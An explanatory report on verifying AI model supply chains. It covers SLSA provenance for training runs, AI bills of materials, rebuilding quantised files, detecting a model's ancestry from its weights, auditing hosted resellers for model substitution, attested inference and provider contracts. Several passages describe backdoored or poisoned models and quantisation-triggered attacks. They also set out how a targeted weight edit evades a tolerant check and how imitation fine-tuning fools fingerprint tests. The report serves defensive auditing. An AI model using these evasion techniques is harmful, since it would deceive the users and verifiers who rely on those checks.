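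A typical research cluster would probably have to change how it works to meet Level 3. The signing key has to be in a store that training jobs cannot reach, and the control plane has to generate or verify the record's contents, with a few exceptions such as the output's digest. Each run needs a fresh environment, and no run may influence another, even within the same project. A cluster whose jobs share a writable disk would break this rule if one job could alter the prepared data that the next one reads.

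The rule on remote access may be the hardest to accept. The platform must not let anyone influence a running build from outside unless the record includes everything they do. If a researcher logs in during training to lower the learning rate, the model changes in a way that the record omits. The company would have to block such logins, and the researcher would have to stop the run, commit the new setting and restart from the last checkpoint, a saved copy of the weights and the training state.

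### Where training fits badly

The example model could reach Level 3 even if bge-m3 had no record, because a SLSA level covers only one build. SLSA's developers chose this deliberately because, if a level also applied to dependencies, every producer would have to wait for the oldest parts of its supply chain, and work would start with the least risky components. That reasoning is sound for a program that uses hundreds of small libraries, but a fine-tuned model inherits most of its behaviour from a single dependency, so a buyer who sees "Build Level 3" could easily assume too much. Stating the base model's level alongside the fine-tuned model's would fix this, and SLSA's format for summarising a verification already has a field for the levels of dependencies.

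Dependency lists are another weak point, since SLSA requires only a best effort at completeness, even at Level 3. A training job that collects web pages as it runs could leave most of its inputs out of the record. Cluster operators can be stricter, for example by letting jobs read only from a store that hashes everything in it.

The size of training data is a weaker objection to hashing it than it seems. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue et al.), a proposal for signed bills of materials for AI, suggests hashing and signing only a sample of the blocks when a dataset runs to petabytes. Sampling protects poorly against poisoning. If the sample covers a random 1% of the blocks and an attacker alters ten, the check misses all ten about 90% of the time. Hashing a full petabyte at 1 GB per second would take one machine 11.6 days, but a hundred machines could do it in under three hours, and the training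 run has to read the data anyway.

Repeating a training run rarely gives identical weights, partly because GPUs add numbers in an order that varies between runs. SLSA does not require reproducible builds, so a cluster can still reach any of the three SLSA levels. But its provenance cannot serve one of the two purposes SLSA gives for it, which is to let others rebuild the artefact. Outsiders cannot confirm the record by repeating the run, which few could afford anyway, so they have to trust the cluster or test the model by other means.

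A large training run lasts for weeks, and when machines fail, the team restarts from a checkpoint. A record of only the final stretch would list a checkpoint as an input and leave the earlier weeks undocumented. It is better to treat each stretch as a separate build that takes the previous checkpoint as a dependency and produces the next one. A 30-day run that restarts every three days would then have ten records, which a user could follow back to the start. If one were missing, the user could not trace the run past that point. If the team changed the data mixture partway through, the records would also show when.

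Closed laboratories pose a different problem because they will not publish their inputs. They may also object to publishing only digests, since anyone with a copy of a public dataset could hash it and learn whether the laboratory had used it. SLSA suggests that customers prefer vendors who back their claims with credible evidence, or that they require certification by an outside auditor. Its draft Build Environment track requires producers of machine images who cannot disclose the full provenance to distribute a signed summary of the verification instead, and the same rule would suit models.

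Such a summary would give a customer the auditor's conclusion without the list of inputs, so if a dataset were later found to be poisoned, only the laboratory could search the list for it. Provenance records are still valuable inside a closed laboratory, but its customers benefit only if the laboratory searches the records and tells them what it finds. SLSA also does not address a producer that deliberately makes a harmful product, so a laboratory that planted a backdoor in its own model could hold a Level 3 record for it.

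### Reducing trust in the cluster's operator

The Build track depends on the platform being trustworthy, and a cluster administrator could falsify any record. SLSA's Build Environment track would reduce this dependence in stages.

At its Level 1, the image the platform uses to start its machines has its own signed provenance. At Level 2, the layer that hosts the virtual machines hashes each one's startup software, operating system kernel and other parts as it starts. The platform compares the signed result with known good values before it assigns the machine a job. This guards against someone with the build platform's administrator credentials, but users still have to trust the underlying cloud provider.

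Level 3 uses security features built into the processor. AMD and Intel make processors that can encrypt a virtual machine's memory, so that the host computer's operator cannot read or alter it, and can sign a measurement of what is running inside. This protected area is called a trusted execution environment. Physical attacks and attacks that infer secrets from side effects, such as timing, remain out of scope.

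The draft does not yet fit large-scale training. It requires a hosted build platform and does not cover builds that run directly on physical machines, which is how many large training jobs run. Its section on distributed builds contains only "TODO".

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a design of this kind built at Intel Labs. When a training pipeline takes in a dataset or a model, a client program hashes it, and a verification service checks the signature and compares the digest with a known good value. The pipeline then runs in a trusted execution environment. At the end, the client records the inputs, the outputs and the state of the machine, and signs the record with a key generated inside that environment. Each record also contains the digest of the record for every input, so a verifier can trace a model back through its earlier stages. A modified version of Sigstore's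 transparency log stores the records.

The prototype uses Intel's hardware and works with Kubeflow, a system for running machine-learning pipelines. Spoczynski and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning the language model BERT and a BGE reranker, which sorts search results and belongs to the same family as bge-m3. Training took less than 8% longer in every test, mostly because generating the records took time. Verification time grew in proportion to model size, and storing earlier results cut it by up to half.

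These figures are encouraging for small jobs like the support-search example, but they are weak evidence about large ones. Spoczynski and colleagues call their measurements preliminary and leave training across many machines to future work. They also name poor support for attesting GPUs, which do most of the arithmetic in large-scale training, as a difficulty. Atlas users still have to trust the chip maker and the operator of the log, instead of the operator of the cluster.

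### From a demonstration to a working pipeline

Google's 2023 proof of concept, SLSA for models, came from the same open-source project that now maintains the model-signing program. The proof of concept trained small image classifiers as automated jobs on GitHub and used existing SLSA tools to produce the signed provenance. This showed that the format could describe a training run, but jobs that small avoid nearly all the difficulties of large-scale training. Two years later, Spoczynski and colleagues wrote that SLSA was only beginning to be used in fine-tuning.

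*Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) focuses on the organisation that receives models, many of which will arrive with no provenance. It proposes a gate that every model, adapter or dataset must pass before entering a trusted environment. The gate looks for training claims, which cover the data, code, software environment, main settings, hardware and logs. It also looks for release claims, which cover the file format, any embedded code, security scan results and the permissions the model needs when it runs. The gate then allows, blocks or quarantines the artefact and records the decision.

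In the worked case, a team downloads a model that has no signing identity and is in a format that can run code when loaded. The gate scans the files, quarantines the model and lists what would release it, such as conversion to a safe format or a valid signature. This is a sensible way to treat the many models without records, because teams would abandon a rule that blocked all such models as soon as an urgent project needed one.

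The paper sets out a position and a plan for testing it, but has no results yet. The planned tests cover a hijacked software package, malicious files from model hubs and models with backdoors. One planned measure is the share of attack steps that trigger at least one rule. A gate that quarantined everything would score perfectly on this measure, so the plan to count false alarms on harmless models is essential. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that the gate cannot fully detect subtle backdoors.

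The most practical account so far came from Dell. At OpenSSF's Community Day in October 2026, Sun and Evans (2026) described adding verifiable provenance to an existing pipeline. They found four gaps: scattered records of where data and models came from, unverifiable training environments, unsigned models, and a pipeline history that someone could alter without a trace. They filled these gaps with existing tools and standards. Marquez, an open-source tool, tracks lineage; an internet-standard attestation method covers the state of the machines; and SLSA and Sigstore cover the models. They built new adapters to turn events from ordinary machine-learning software into signed statements.

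According to Sun and Evans, the combined system lets a stage proceed only with valid attestations, and it detects stages that are unverified or run in the wrong order. This is good evidence that a company can do this without inventing new cryptography or waiting for the SLSA drafts, but not that many companies have. They began their talk by observing that AI models remain outside frameworks such as SLSA, in-toto and bills of materials.

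### Bills of materials and a model's parents

Bills of materials are more detailed than SLSA provenance. In the support-search example, the provenance has a single digest for the container image. The image may hold several hundred software libraries, and its bill of materials would list them with their versions and licences. If someone finds a serious flaw in one library, the company needs both records. It searches its bills of materials for the affected images, then its provenance records for the models trained with those images.

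The main formats for bills of materials, CycloneDX and SPDX, can both describe models. Tan and colleagues chose CycloneDX for their release claims. SPDX's AI extension has fields for details such as the energy used in training, but not for the number of arithmetic operations it took, which some European legislation now regulates. Grác and Ukrop report that no standard for AI bills of materials has broad adoption, and that MITRE, a US research organisation, is leading work on another with partners including Red Hat.

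CycloneDX and SPDX can both record a model's parent. In CycloneDX, a component can have a pedigree that lists its ancestors. In SPDX, a producer states relationships between items, such as that one is a descendant of another or that a model was trained on a given dataset. SLSA provenance has no special field for a parent and lists it among the dependencies like any other input. The support-search model's record therefore contains 3c07, the digest of bge-m3, and a user can look for another record whose subject is 3c07. If one exists, it leads to the inputs of bge-m3.

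This works only if both parties identify the parent model the same way. If a fine-tuner records bge-m3 by its Hugging Face commit and the publisher records it by the root digest of the folder, the two records will not match. SLSA allows several kinds of digest for one input, so a careful producer will record both.

A parent entry in a bill of materials is usually just the producer's statement. Grác and Ukrop observe that most users cannot verify that a bill of materials matches what they received. Their team is building a tool to help producers fill one in, whose first phase relies on manual entry. A dependency that a Level 3 cluster recorded as it loaded the file is better evidence than an entry someone typed in afterwards. For models without such a record, Grác and Ukrop suggest comparing the weights of parent and child, because they expect fine-tuning to change the early layers least.

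TAIBOM ties these entries together cryptographically. It represents the datasets, the training code, the trained system, the weights, the configuration and the system that serves users as separate objects. The producer signs and versions each object, and each refers to the objects it came from. A user can follow the links from a running service back to its training data, or from a known software flaw forward to the services it affects.

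Safronov and colleagues compare TAIBOM, their own design, with CycloneDX and SPDX on four tasks and find it better at each. They compare features on paper and do not measure how well any of the formats works in use. Their strongest criticism is that the existing formats do not use signatures to bind a model's description to its files. A company could address much of this by signing a CycloneDX or SPDX document as an attestation about the model's digest.

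TAIBOM also leaves open how a producer would withdraw trust from everything built on a dataset that turns out to be poisoned. The signed statement that a model was trained on that dataset would still be true, but users should no longer trust the model. Safronov and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

### Why the model signature should leave the other records out

A published model may thus come with a signature, a provenance record and a bill of materials. The model signature could also cover the other two, so that nobody can remove them unnoticed. ralphbean argues against this in *OMS model signature and other attestations*, issue 586 of the model-signing project.

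In a companion issue, *How do we recommend that OMS signatures and other attestations be named*, ralphbean follows one model from its producer to a hub, then to a company's security team, internal registry and quality team. Each party may add a signed statement, such as a scan result or a test report. The proposal is to append them all to one file stored beside the model. If the producer's signature included the digest of that file, the first addition would break the signature. To discard one old statement, a company would have to discard the producer's signature too.

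ralphbean considers the obvious objection, that a user may want to know if someone has deleted the provenance record. The reply is that users can adopt a policy of rejecting any model that lacks a provenance record from a named signer. The policy detects the deletion whatever the model signature covers.

This reply is convincing for a company that already knows which records to expect, but less so for a first-time user, who may not know that the publisher issued a provenance record and so will not notice if it is missing. Publishers can help by announcing which records accompany their models, somewhere other than the folder an attacker might alter.

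ralphbean also opposes putting information about the training data or process into the model signature when a separate attestation can hold it. Red Hat presents the opposite possibility as an advantage, noting that the signed manifest can include details of datasets and hardware. A single file is simpler for a small publisher. But the person who signs a release may have no direct knowledge of what happened on the cluster, and separate statements let the cluster sign for the training run while the publisher signs for the release. Separation is the better default, provided that the verification software leaves attestation files out of its comparison.

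## The case for checking a model without relying on its publisher

Signatures and provenance records are claims by interested parties. The laboratory that signs a release wants people to use it, the company that trained the model owns the cluster that writes the training record, and a reseller earns more if customers believe its price list. Most of these claims are probably true, but a buyer who can recompute the file or test the service has less need to rely on them.

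People also often use something other than what the publisher signed, such as a third party's quantised file or a hosted model. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to rebuild quantised files from their sources, infer a model's ancestry from its weights, test hosted models by their answers, and use hardware attestation to check what a provider runs.

### Rebuilding a quantised file

If quantisation always gives the same output for the same inputs, anyone with those inputs can repeat it and compare digests. Some ordinary software can already be checked this way, including over 96% of the packages in one release of Debian, a Linux system, which are byte-for-byte identical when rebuilt. Liu and Tsai asked what share of popular GGUF files a third party could rebuild bit for bit, and called it the Independent Verifiability Rate.

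They examined one file from each of the 198 usable repositories in their August 2026 sample, usually the popular four-bit type Q4_K_M, and downloaded only the first 8 to 16 MB, where the file describes itself. A rebuilder needs four inputs:

- the full-precision weights
- the version of the quantising program
- the importance matrix (statistics, computed from sample text, on which weights matter most), if the quantiser used one
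- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the quantising program

None of the 198 repositories supplied all four. For 148 (75%), a stranger could get the weights and any importance matrix, and lacked only a record of the program's version and environment. That count is generous because it accepts weights from the declared base model, which for a fine-tuned model are the parent's. If the repository itself has to hold a full-precision file, the count falls to 111. Nineteen model cards listed the llama.cpp release the quantiser used, but none listed the compiler, the processor type or the relevant arithmetic setting.

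No file passed, partly because GGUF has no standard field for the build environment, so metadata alone could not have been enough. Some files can still be rebuilt by guessing the environment, and Liu and Tsai found at least three. But the checker learns little from a failed rebuild, because a file built as its publisher claims can also fail to match when the guess is wrong.

### Why compiler settings change the weights

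A Q4_K_M file stores weights in small blocks. Each block has four-bit codes and a scale, and a weight is roughly its code times the scale. The quantization program searches for the scale that loses the least accuracy, which takes many calculations of the form a × b + c. Some builds do this in one fused step and round once, while others multiply, round, add and round again. With three significant digits, 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 comes to 0.01 in two steps, because 5.6088 is first rounded to 5.61. The fused step gives 0.0088. When two candidate scales are nearly tied, a difference this small can change which one the program picks, and that can change the codes in the whole block.

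Liu and Tsai quantised the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on an Apple computer and on a Linux machine with an x86 processor. Each machine reproduced its own output every time, but three of the four file types differed between the machines. The fourth, Q8_0, which does not use the search, matched. Turning off fused arithmetic made all four types identical and had no measurable effect on quality. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 10.750 instead of 10.744. A proposal to make this setting the default in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

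Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files, bartowski's Q4_K_M and Q8_0 versions of four Qwen models. Bartowski discloses more than most quantisers, but with only the disclosed inputs and the standard settings, they reproduced one of the eight. The model cards omitted the arithmetic setting and the recipe. The recipe was needed because "Q4_K_M" names a mixture of precisions, and bartowski had departed from the standard mixture for some parts of the newer models. With both inputs supplied, seven of the eight files matched on the x86 machine and five on the Apple. The two additional failures on the Apple were harmless, because the two machines encode blocks of zeros differently. The eighth file was made with an older llama.cpp release whose compiled code depends on the processor of the machine that builds it, and none of six attempted builds reproduced the file.

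The importance matrix was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same sample text with the same release, and none of its 186 entries exactly matched the original. The typical difference was about 0.005%, yet quantising with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 weight arrays. Anyone who quantises a model and wants others to be able to check the file therefore has to publish the matrix itself.

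Liu and Tsai propose that the quantiser sign a manifest of all the inputs. Independent rebuilders would repeat the calculation and post signed results to a transparency log, which ordinary users would read instead of rebuilding the model themselves. If an honest calculation can produce only one result, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose a file that differs from it.

Rebuilding a quantised file to check it protects against a quantiser who cheats during quantisation, but not against harm already in the inputs. In the Mind the Gap attack, the attacker prepares full-precision weights that behave normally until someone quantises them. An honest rebuild then reproduces the harmful file exactly, and the check passes. A quantiser could also choose an importance matrix for a bad purpose or include a malicious chat template. The manifest would record either choice without showing whether it was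 harmless.

### Checking only a sample

Since rebuilding a whole model takes effort, a checker might rebuild only some randomly chosen blocks. A 7-billion-parameter model has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If an attacker has altered a fraction f of them, the chance that k random checks miss every altered block is about (1 − f)^k. For f = 0.1% and k = 3,000, this is 0.999^3000, or about 5%, even though the checks cover only about 0.01% of the file.

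However, the attacker decides how many blocks to alter. If they alter 100 instead of 27,000, the same 3,000 checks find one only about 1% of the time, and a 95% chance of finding one requires roughly 810,000 checks. Each checked block needs about 25 digests to tie it to the quantiser's signed commitment, so 810,000 checks need up to 0.65 GB of digests. The checker would also have to download the 14 GB of source weights to confirm that they are the signed ones. Liu and Tsai therefore prefer to rebuild the whole file, and these figures support that choice, since a careful attacker will change as little as possible.

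### How a targeted edit passes a tolerant test

A checker who does not know the build environment could instead accept small differences and look for suspicious ones. Liu and Tsai found that 0.22% of the weights differed between two honest builds on the Apple machine, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Tampering with a stored four-bit code moves a weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, some 20 times as far. A test can therefore look for tampering by counting the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

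The test has to tolerate as much variation as untampered builds produce. Across the environments that Liu and Tsai compared, it flagged up to 0.19% of weights without any tampering. With the alarm threshold set at 0.19%, the test caught every model in which they had randomly altered at least 0.2% of the weights. Below that threshold, an attacker could make about two million random changes to a 1.5-billion-parameter model undetected.

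A targeted attacker needs to change far fewer weights. To score a possible next word, this model multiplies its internal state by that word's list of numbers and adds the products. An attacker can change each number slightly in whichever direction raises the total. If a thousand changes each add 0.004, the score rises by 4, which is about the gain Liu and Tsai achieved without any change exceeding the test's threshold. Their edited model completed "the opposite of hot is" with "hot", and the attack worked on two of the three prompts they tried. The test measures how many weights changed and by how much, but the damage depends on whether the changes push the score in the same direction. An exact comparison of digests would catch the edit.

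### Reading a model's ancestry from its weights

Rebuilding requires a declared source, which is sometimes missing or doubtful. For example, a company may say it trained a model from scratch while others suspect it is a modified copy. In 2026, Cisco released a free tool for such cases, the Model Provenance Kit.

Comparing two models' weights can show whether one was fine-tuned from the other, because training starts from random numbers. Models trained independently end up with unrelated weights even if they share a design, whereas fine-tuning usually changes the weights only a little. If fine-tuning shifts a vector of a million weights by 5% of its length in an unrelated direction, the cosine similarity between the old and new vectors is about 0.999, where 1 means they point the same way. For two unrelated random vectors, it is typically within 0.001 of zero.

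The kit first quickly compares the two models' designs. If that is inconclusive, it compares the weights in five ways and combines the results into a score from 0 to 1.

| Signal | What the kit compares |
|---|---|
| Embedding anchor similarity | How the vectors for different tokens lie relative to one another |
| Embedding norm distribution | The lengths of those vectors, which reflect how common each token was in training |
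| Norm layer fingerprint | The small normalisation layers, which fine-tuning barely changes |
| Layer energy profile | How the overall size of the weights varies from the first layer to the last |
| Weight-value cosine | The weights themselves, in a sample of corresponding layers |

The kit ignores tokenizers when it computes the score, because unrelated models often share one. Cisco tested it on 55 related and 56 unrelated pairs of models, counting a score of 0.70 or more as a match. The kit misclassified four of the 111 pairs, for an accuracy of 96%. All four involved extreme changes, either distilling a 12-layer model (training a smaller model to imitate it) into one with four layers of half the width, or rebuilding the vocabulary for a specialised field and continuing training.

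Cisco built both the tool and the benchmark, and tuned how much each signal counts. Accuracy may be lower on pairs that outsiders choose, and lower still when someone is trying to hide a model's origin.

Cisco also published a definition of what the tool is meant to detect. Two models are related only if a chain of derivation connects their weights, through steps such as fine-tuning, quantisation, merging or distillation. A shared architecture, tokenizer or training dataset is not enough. Llama 2 and OpenLLaMA, for example, have the same architecture and tokenizer but count as independent because their makers trained them separately. Cisco treats doubtful pairs as unrelated, reasoning that a false match can lead to a wrongful licensing accusation.

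Weight comparison cannot detect every relationship that Cisco's definition covers. A distilled model, for example, may have learned everything from its teacher without inheriting any of its weights. Cisco also says the quick first stage can classify two models as related if their architecture specifications are identical, which the definition does not accept as evidence. Anyone who plans to act on a match should therefore confirm it by comparing the weights.

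A high score also does not rule out tampering. Grác and Ukrop describe an attack called ROME, which changes one fact a model has learned, such as the city where the Eiffel Tower stands, by altering relatively few weights. They know of no method that detects it. A model edited this way would almost certainly still match its parent on Cisco's score, and correctly, since it descends from that parent.

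### Testing a hosted model through its answers

Customers of a hosted model don't have its weights, so they have to check its answers instead. In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) collected about ten answers to each prompt from a service and from a reference copy of the model, then tested whether the two sets could have come from the same source. In the summer of 2024, 11 of 31 commercial endpoints (addresses at which a provider serves a model) differed from Meta's released Llama weights. The test's median detection rate was 77.4% across several kinds of alteration.

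An honest provider can change a model's answers without substituting the model, by adding its own instructions, choosing a different temperature (how random the answers are) or penalising repetition. In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied Gao's test to honest services running under six ordinary configurations, and it raised a false alarm in 29 of 30 trials. Much of the work in 2026 has therefore gone into distinguishing model substitution from changes in settings.

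Fang and colleagues check resellers' models by asking obscure factual questions. All good models answer questions about common facts correctly, and a model's answers about very obscure ones vary from one attempt to the next. In between are questions to which a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one that other models seldom give. The auditor finds such questions through the official service, measures how often that service's answers differ from its earlier ones, and then puts the same questions to the reseller. The official Claude Opus 4.6 service gave inconsistent answers to 4.3% of 681 questions, while one reseller's version differed from the official answers on 47.9%.

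*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses even simpler questions, such as asking the model to pick from a list of numbers or colours. Each model tends to favour certain answers, so 250 requests spread over five questions give a recognisable pattern. The test can still raise an alarm if a reseller changes the settings of a genuine model, and it cannot on its own distinguish this from a substituted model.

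A reseller might also replace the model on only a fraction of requests, which *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) calls dilution. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, designed their test for this case. They run the claimed model themselves and measure how surprising it finds each answer from the service. For every token they take the surprisal s, the negative logarithm of the probability that the claimed model gave to that token, and subtract the value H that the model would expect on average. An answer's score is

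z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

where σ² is the variance of the surprisal at each token. The auditor picks the temperature at which the scores of all 200 answers balance around zero, which absorbs most differences in settings. The auditor then counts the answers that still score above 3, and raises the alarm if there are more than honest configurations produce.

For short answers from Qwen3.8-27B, the test flags a reseller when at least eight of 200 answers stand out. A reseller that replaces 10% of the answers sends about 20 substitutes. If the substitute is a DeepSeek model, the test detects the replacement every time. If it is the previous Qwen release from one outside provider, the test succeeds 33% of the time, or 62% with 400 requests. In the hardest case, longer answers from that older release on its developer's own platform, the detection rate never exceeded 7%.

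| Test | What the auditor needs | Detection | False alarms | Cost per audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | The official service | All 155 full substitutions among 16 endpoints | None in 16 retests of the genuine model | Up to $0.67 |
| Miao and colleagues | The official service | High rates across 240 pairings of 16 models | Changed settings can cause them | $0.003 to $0.048 |
| Mei and colleagues | The model's weights and a GPU | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings, with 10% of answers replaced | At most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes of GPU time |

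The low false-alarm rate in the last row depends on how well the auditor guesses what honest providers do. When Mei and colleagues left repetition and presence penalties out of their list of honest settings, the test wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits on short answers. An endpoint documented as adding its own instructions failed 79% of audits on short answers and 99% on longer ones, even with the full list.

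A dishonest reseller that recognises the test questions can send them to the genuine model, so Fang and colleagues generate fresh questions that look like ordinary requests. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (Zhang, Li and Wang, 2026) showed that a provider can also cheaply fine-tune a weaker model to imitate a stronger one well enough to pass representative fingerprint tests. For models that act as agents, *AgentProv* (2026) proposes comparing the tools a model chooses instead of the text it writes, on the grounds that text is becoming a less reliable guide. This test distinguished all 630 pairs of models in its evaluation.

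### What audits of resellers have found

*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examines "shadow APIs", services that resell access to leading models in places where the official provider does not sell it, without saying where the access comes from. It found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had shut down by the time of writing.

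They audited three of the services on eight models each, using LLMmap, a tool that matches a model's answers to a database of known models. At 11 of the 24 endpoints (46%), the answers matched a different model from the one being sold. Two services selling GPT-5, for example, gave answers resembling those of GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. In a controlled trial with known models, the tool wrongly flagged 3% of genuine endpoints and missed 5% of substitutes.

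The 45.83% figure probably overstates deliberate downgrading. Two of the 11 mismatches pointed to a larger, more expensive model than the one on sale (GPT-4o instead of GPT-4o-mini, and GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-mini), and a reseller has no obvious reason to make that substitution. LLMmap also gave false alarms in 19 of 30 trials when Fang and colleagues varied the settings of honest services, though they were comparing it with their own method. Zhang and colleagues themselves say that a match supports a model's identity but doesn't prove it.

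Passing the identity test did not guarantee quality either. On a set of medical exam questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through Google's own service but about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though LLMmap identified the right model at all three. Such a drop harms customers whether it comes from a swapped model or a changed setting.

Fang and colleagues audited other platforms and flagged 7 of 28 endpoints, two of them close to the threshold. Six of the seven sold Claude models. Seven platforms sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a higher price, and the test flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which sell many companies' models through one interface. Besides substituted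 models, it found models that lost track of earlier parts of a conversation and charges that differed from announced prices. These studies audited selected services rather than a sample of the whole market, so they show that substitution is a real risk among resellers but not how common it is.

### Attested inference

A cooperative provider can offer stronger evidence than its answers. In attested inference, the provider runs the model in a trusted execution environment, the same kind of protected hardware that Atlas uses for training. The processor measures the software loaded at launch, and the GPU reports its own state. Both sign their reports with keys that trace back to the chip makers. The customer's software checks the signatures and compares the measurements with the expected values before it sends any data.

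A launch measurement does not by itself identify the weights, because the machine may load them from disk afterwards. The measured software therefore has to hash the weights and refuse any that do not match a stated digest. For an open-weight model, the digest can come from the publisher's OMS manifest, so the customer learns that the service runs the released model. For a closed model, the customer has no outside digest to compare, so attestation can show that the weights have not changed since last month, or that they are the ones an evaluator tested, but not what they are.

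Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured how much confidential computing slows models by running the same models on the same machine with it on and off. Well-configured systems lost about 1% to 3% of their speed. Poorly configured ones lost 30% to 40%, largely because every command to the GPU must cross an encrypted channel. In one test, a program that sent about 181 commands per step ran 2.4 times slower with protection on, but combining them into one command cut the slowdown to 4%. On NVIDIA's older H100 chips, Chrapek and Copik (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, found a loss of 4% to 8%. *EnclaveX* (2026) describes a system that adds attestation to an already protected machine without slowing it further.

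Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company in this field, and they measured only speed. They assumed the hardware was secure and did not time the attestation. Customers also have to trust Intel and NVIDIA instead of the provider. *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) proposes trusting less hardware by having a small protected program on the main processor check the results of an ordinary GPU.

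### Cost, access and trust

One rebuilder can serve everyone who downloads the same file, and a test of a hosted model costs less than a dollar, so independent checking is less expensive than its critics say. Rebuilding would cost too much if each user had to do it, because each would need the source weights, the right version of the program, the right compiler settings and the skill to interpret a mismatch. For a hosted model, the larger expense is the expert time needed to decide what a failed test means. Fang and colleagues describe their test as a screening method, so a buyer whose reseller fails it should ask for an explanation before accusing the reseller.

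A more serious difficulty is that providers rarely expose what the tests need. No quantiser in Liu and Tsai's sample recorded the full build environment. Mei and colleagues' test requires the weights, which rules out closed models. The tests by Fang and by Miao work on closed models, but they treat the official service as the reference, so they can catch a reseller but cannot audit the original provider. If the company that made a model quietly replaces it, the customer can compare the service only with the service's past behaviour. According to *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026), outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and do not control the prompts, sampling or logs. Attestation would solve much of this, but only the provider can enable it.

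For many buyers, a trusted publisher is enough. An organisation that downloads a signed model directly from the laboratory, or buys access from the company that trained it, avoids the intermediaries that most of these tests target. If the laboratory also quantises its own models and signs the results, there is no third party to check. The buyer still depends on the laboratory's honesty and security, but rebuilding and testing against an official reference would not reveal a flaw already in the original model.

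Independent checks are most useful where someone between the laboratory and the user profits from a substitution or could hide a change, as may happen with a discounted reseller, an unknown quantiser or a model of doubtful origin. A company that uses any of these should run the inexpensive tests before it signs up and repeat them afterwards, because the service may later switch to a different model.

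## The case for binding providers by contract, and what providers promise now

A customer of a hosted model has no file to hash, and the tests that catch dishonest resellers cannot audit the original provider. Suppose an intruder gets into a provider's servers on a Monday and edits the chat template so that the model favours one brand of pump, and the provider's engineers find and remove the edit on Thursday. An engineering firm that used the model that week now has three days of slanted advice in its files that it cannot tell apart from the rest. The firm can review its decisions only if the provider tells it what happened and between which dates.

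Buyers therefore want providers to promise in the contract to disclose incidents. A provider that has made no such promise has good reasons to keep quiet, because it loses customers when an incident becomes known, and few outsiders could ever prove that one took place. The promise makes keeping quiet a breach of contract and gives a claim to any customer that later learns of the incident. A contract can also require disclosure of events that no reporting law covers.

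A duty to notify is weaker than a signature check because it depends on the provider detecting the event and admitting it. If its engineers never find the edited template, the provider owes no notice.

### The suppliers' objections

The fullest public record of suppliers' views dates from 2026, when the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs contracts that US federal agencies buy from, invited comments on a draft clause for purchases of large language models (LLMs). The trade associations that responded accepted the clause's aim of protecting government data but objected to much of what it would require of suppliers.

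One difficulty is that a provider serves thousands of customers from the same machines and the same copy of a model. If one contract forbids changes without 30 days' notice and another requires security fixes within two days, the provider can't honour both unless it runs a separate copy for one of the customers. That copy needs its own GPUs, which sit idle whenever the customer isn't sending requests. This is a good reason not to let each customer write its own rules about changes, but a provider can still promise notices, since it can send the same message to everyone.

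Early notices are also often wrong. Suppose a provider investigates 40 suspicious events in a year and two turn out to be real intrusions. If the provider must report every suspected intrusion, customers get 40 notices, 38 of them false alarms, and many will stop reading them. If it must report only confirmed ones, customers get two notices, but later, and the provider decides when an event counts as confirmed. GSA's first draft required notice on suspicion, but asked only for the facts "to the extent known at the time" and for daily updates afterwards.

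Providers also need to change their models quickly. When someone finds a prompt that defeats a model's safeguards, the provider wants to block it the same day. If the provider had to give a month's notice first, the prompt would keep working and more people would learn about the weakness.

In *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026), the Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement explains that most contractors that sell AI services build on another company's model, and that company's standard terms may rule out duties a buyer wants to impose. Such a contractor cannot force the model company to keep particular logs, restrict which employees read customers' data, or reveal how it configured the model. The Coalition asked GSA not to hold contractors liable when a model company refuses to cooperate.

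The Coalition's members sell to the government and gain from lighter duties, so its claims about what is impossible should be treated with some caution. A contractor can choose a different model company or pay for better terms, though a small integrator has little leverage over a large model company. The Coalition's description of the standard terms also supports the buyers' case, because if an integrator cannot find out what the company has done to the model, the integrator's customers cannot either.

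Developers of open-weight models are even harder to bind by contract. A laboratory that publishes weights for anyone to download has no agreement with the companies that later sell services built on them. PSC (2026), a trade association of government contractors, called it unworkable to pass the clause's duties down to such developers.

### What existing clauses would cover

Contracts for online software usually require the provider to report breaches of customers' data and include a service-level agreement (SLA) that promises a certain amount of uptime. If uptime falls below that level, the provider credits part of the customer's fee.

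A promise of 99.9% uptime allows about 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. A customer that pays $20,000 a month and is entitled to a 10% credit would get $2,000 back after a longer outage. In the pump example, the service answered every request, so uptime was 100% and the customer would get no credit. Even if the credit did apply, it would be based on the customer's fee, not on the loss caused by the bad advice.

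Providers of hosted models also announce when they will withdraw a model. Zava (2026) describes a recent case in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*. On 30 September 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that one version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would retire on 30 November, and it recommended a successor. OpenAI had also scheduled the shutdown of its Evals tools, which customers use to test models, for 30 November. A customer relying on those tools to judge a replacement would have had to rebuild its tests while changing models.

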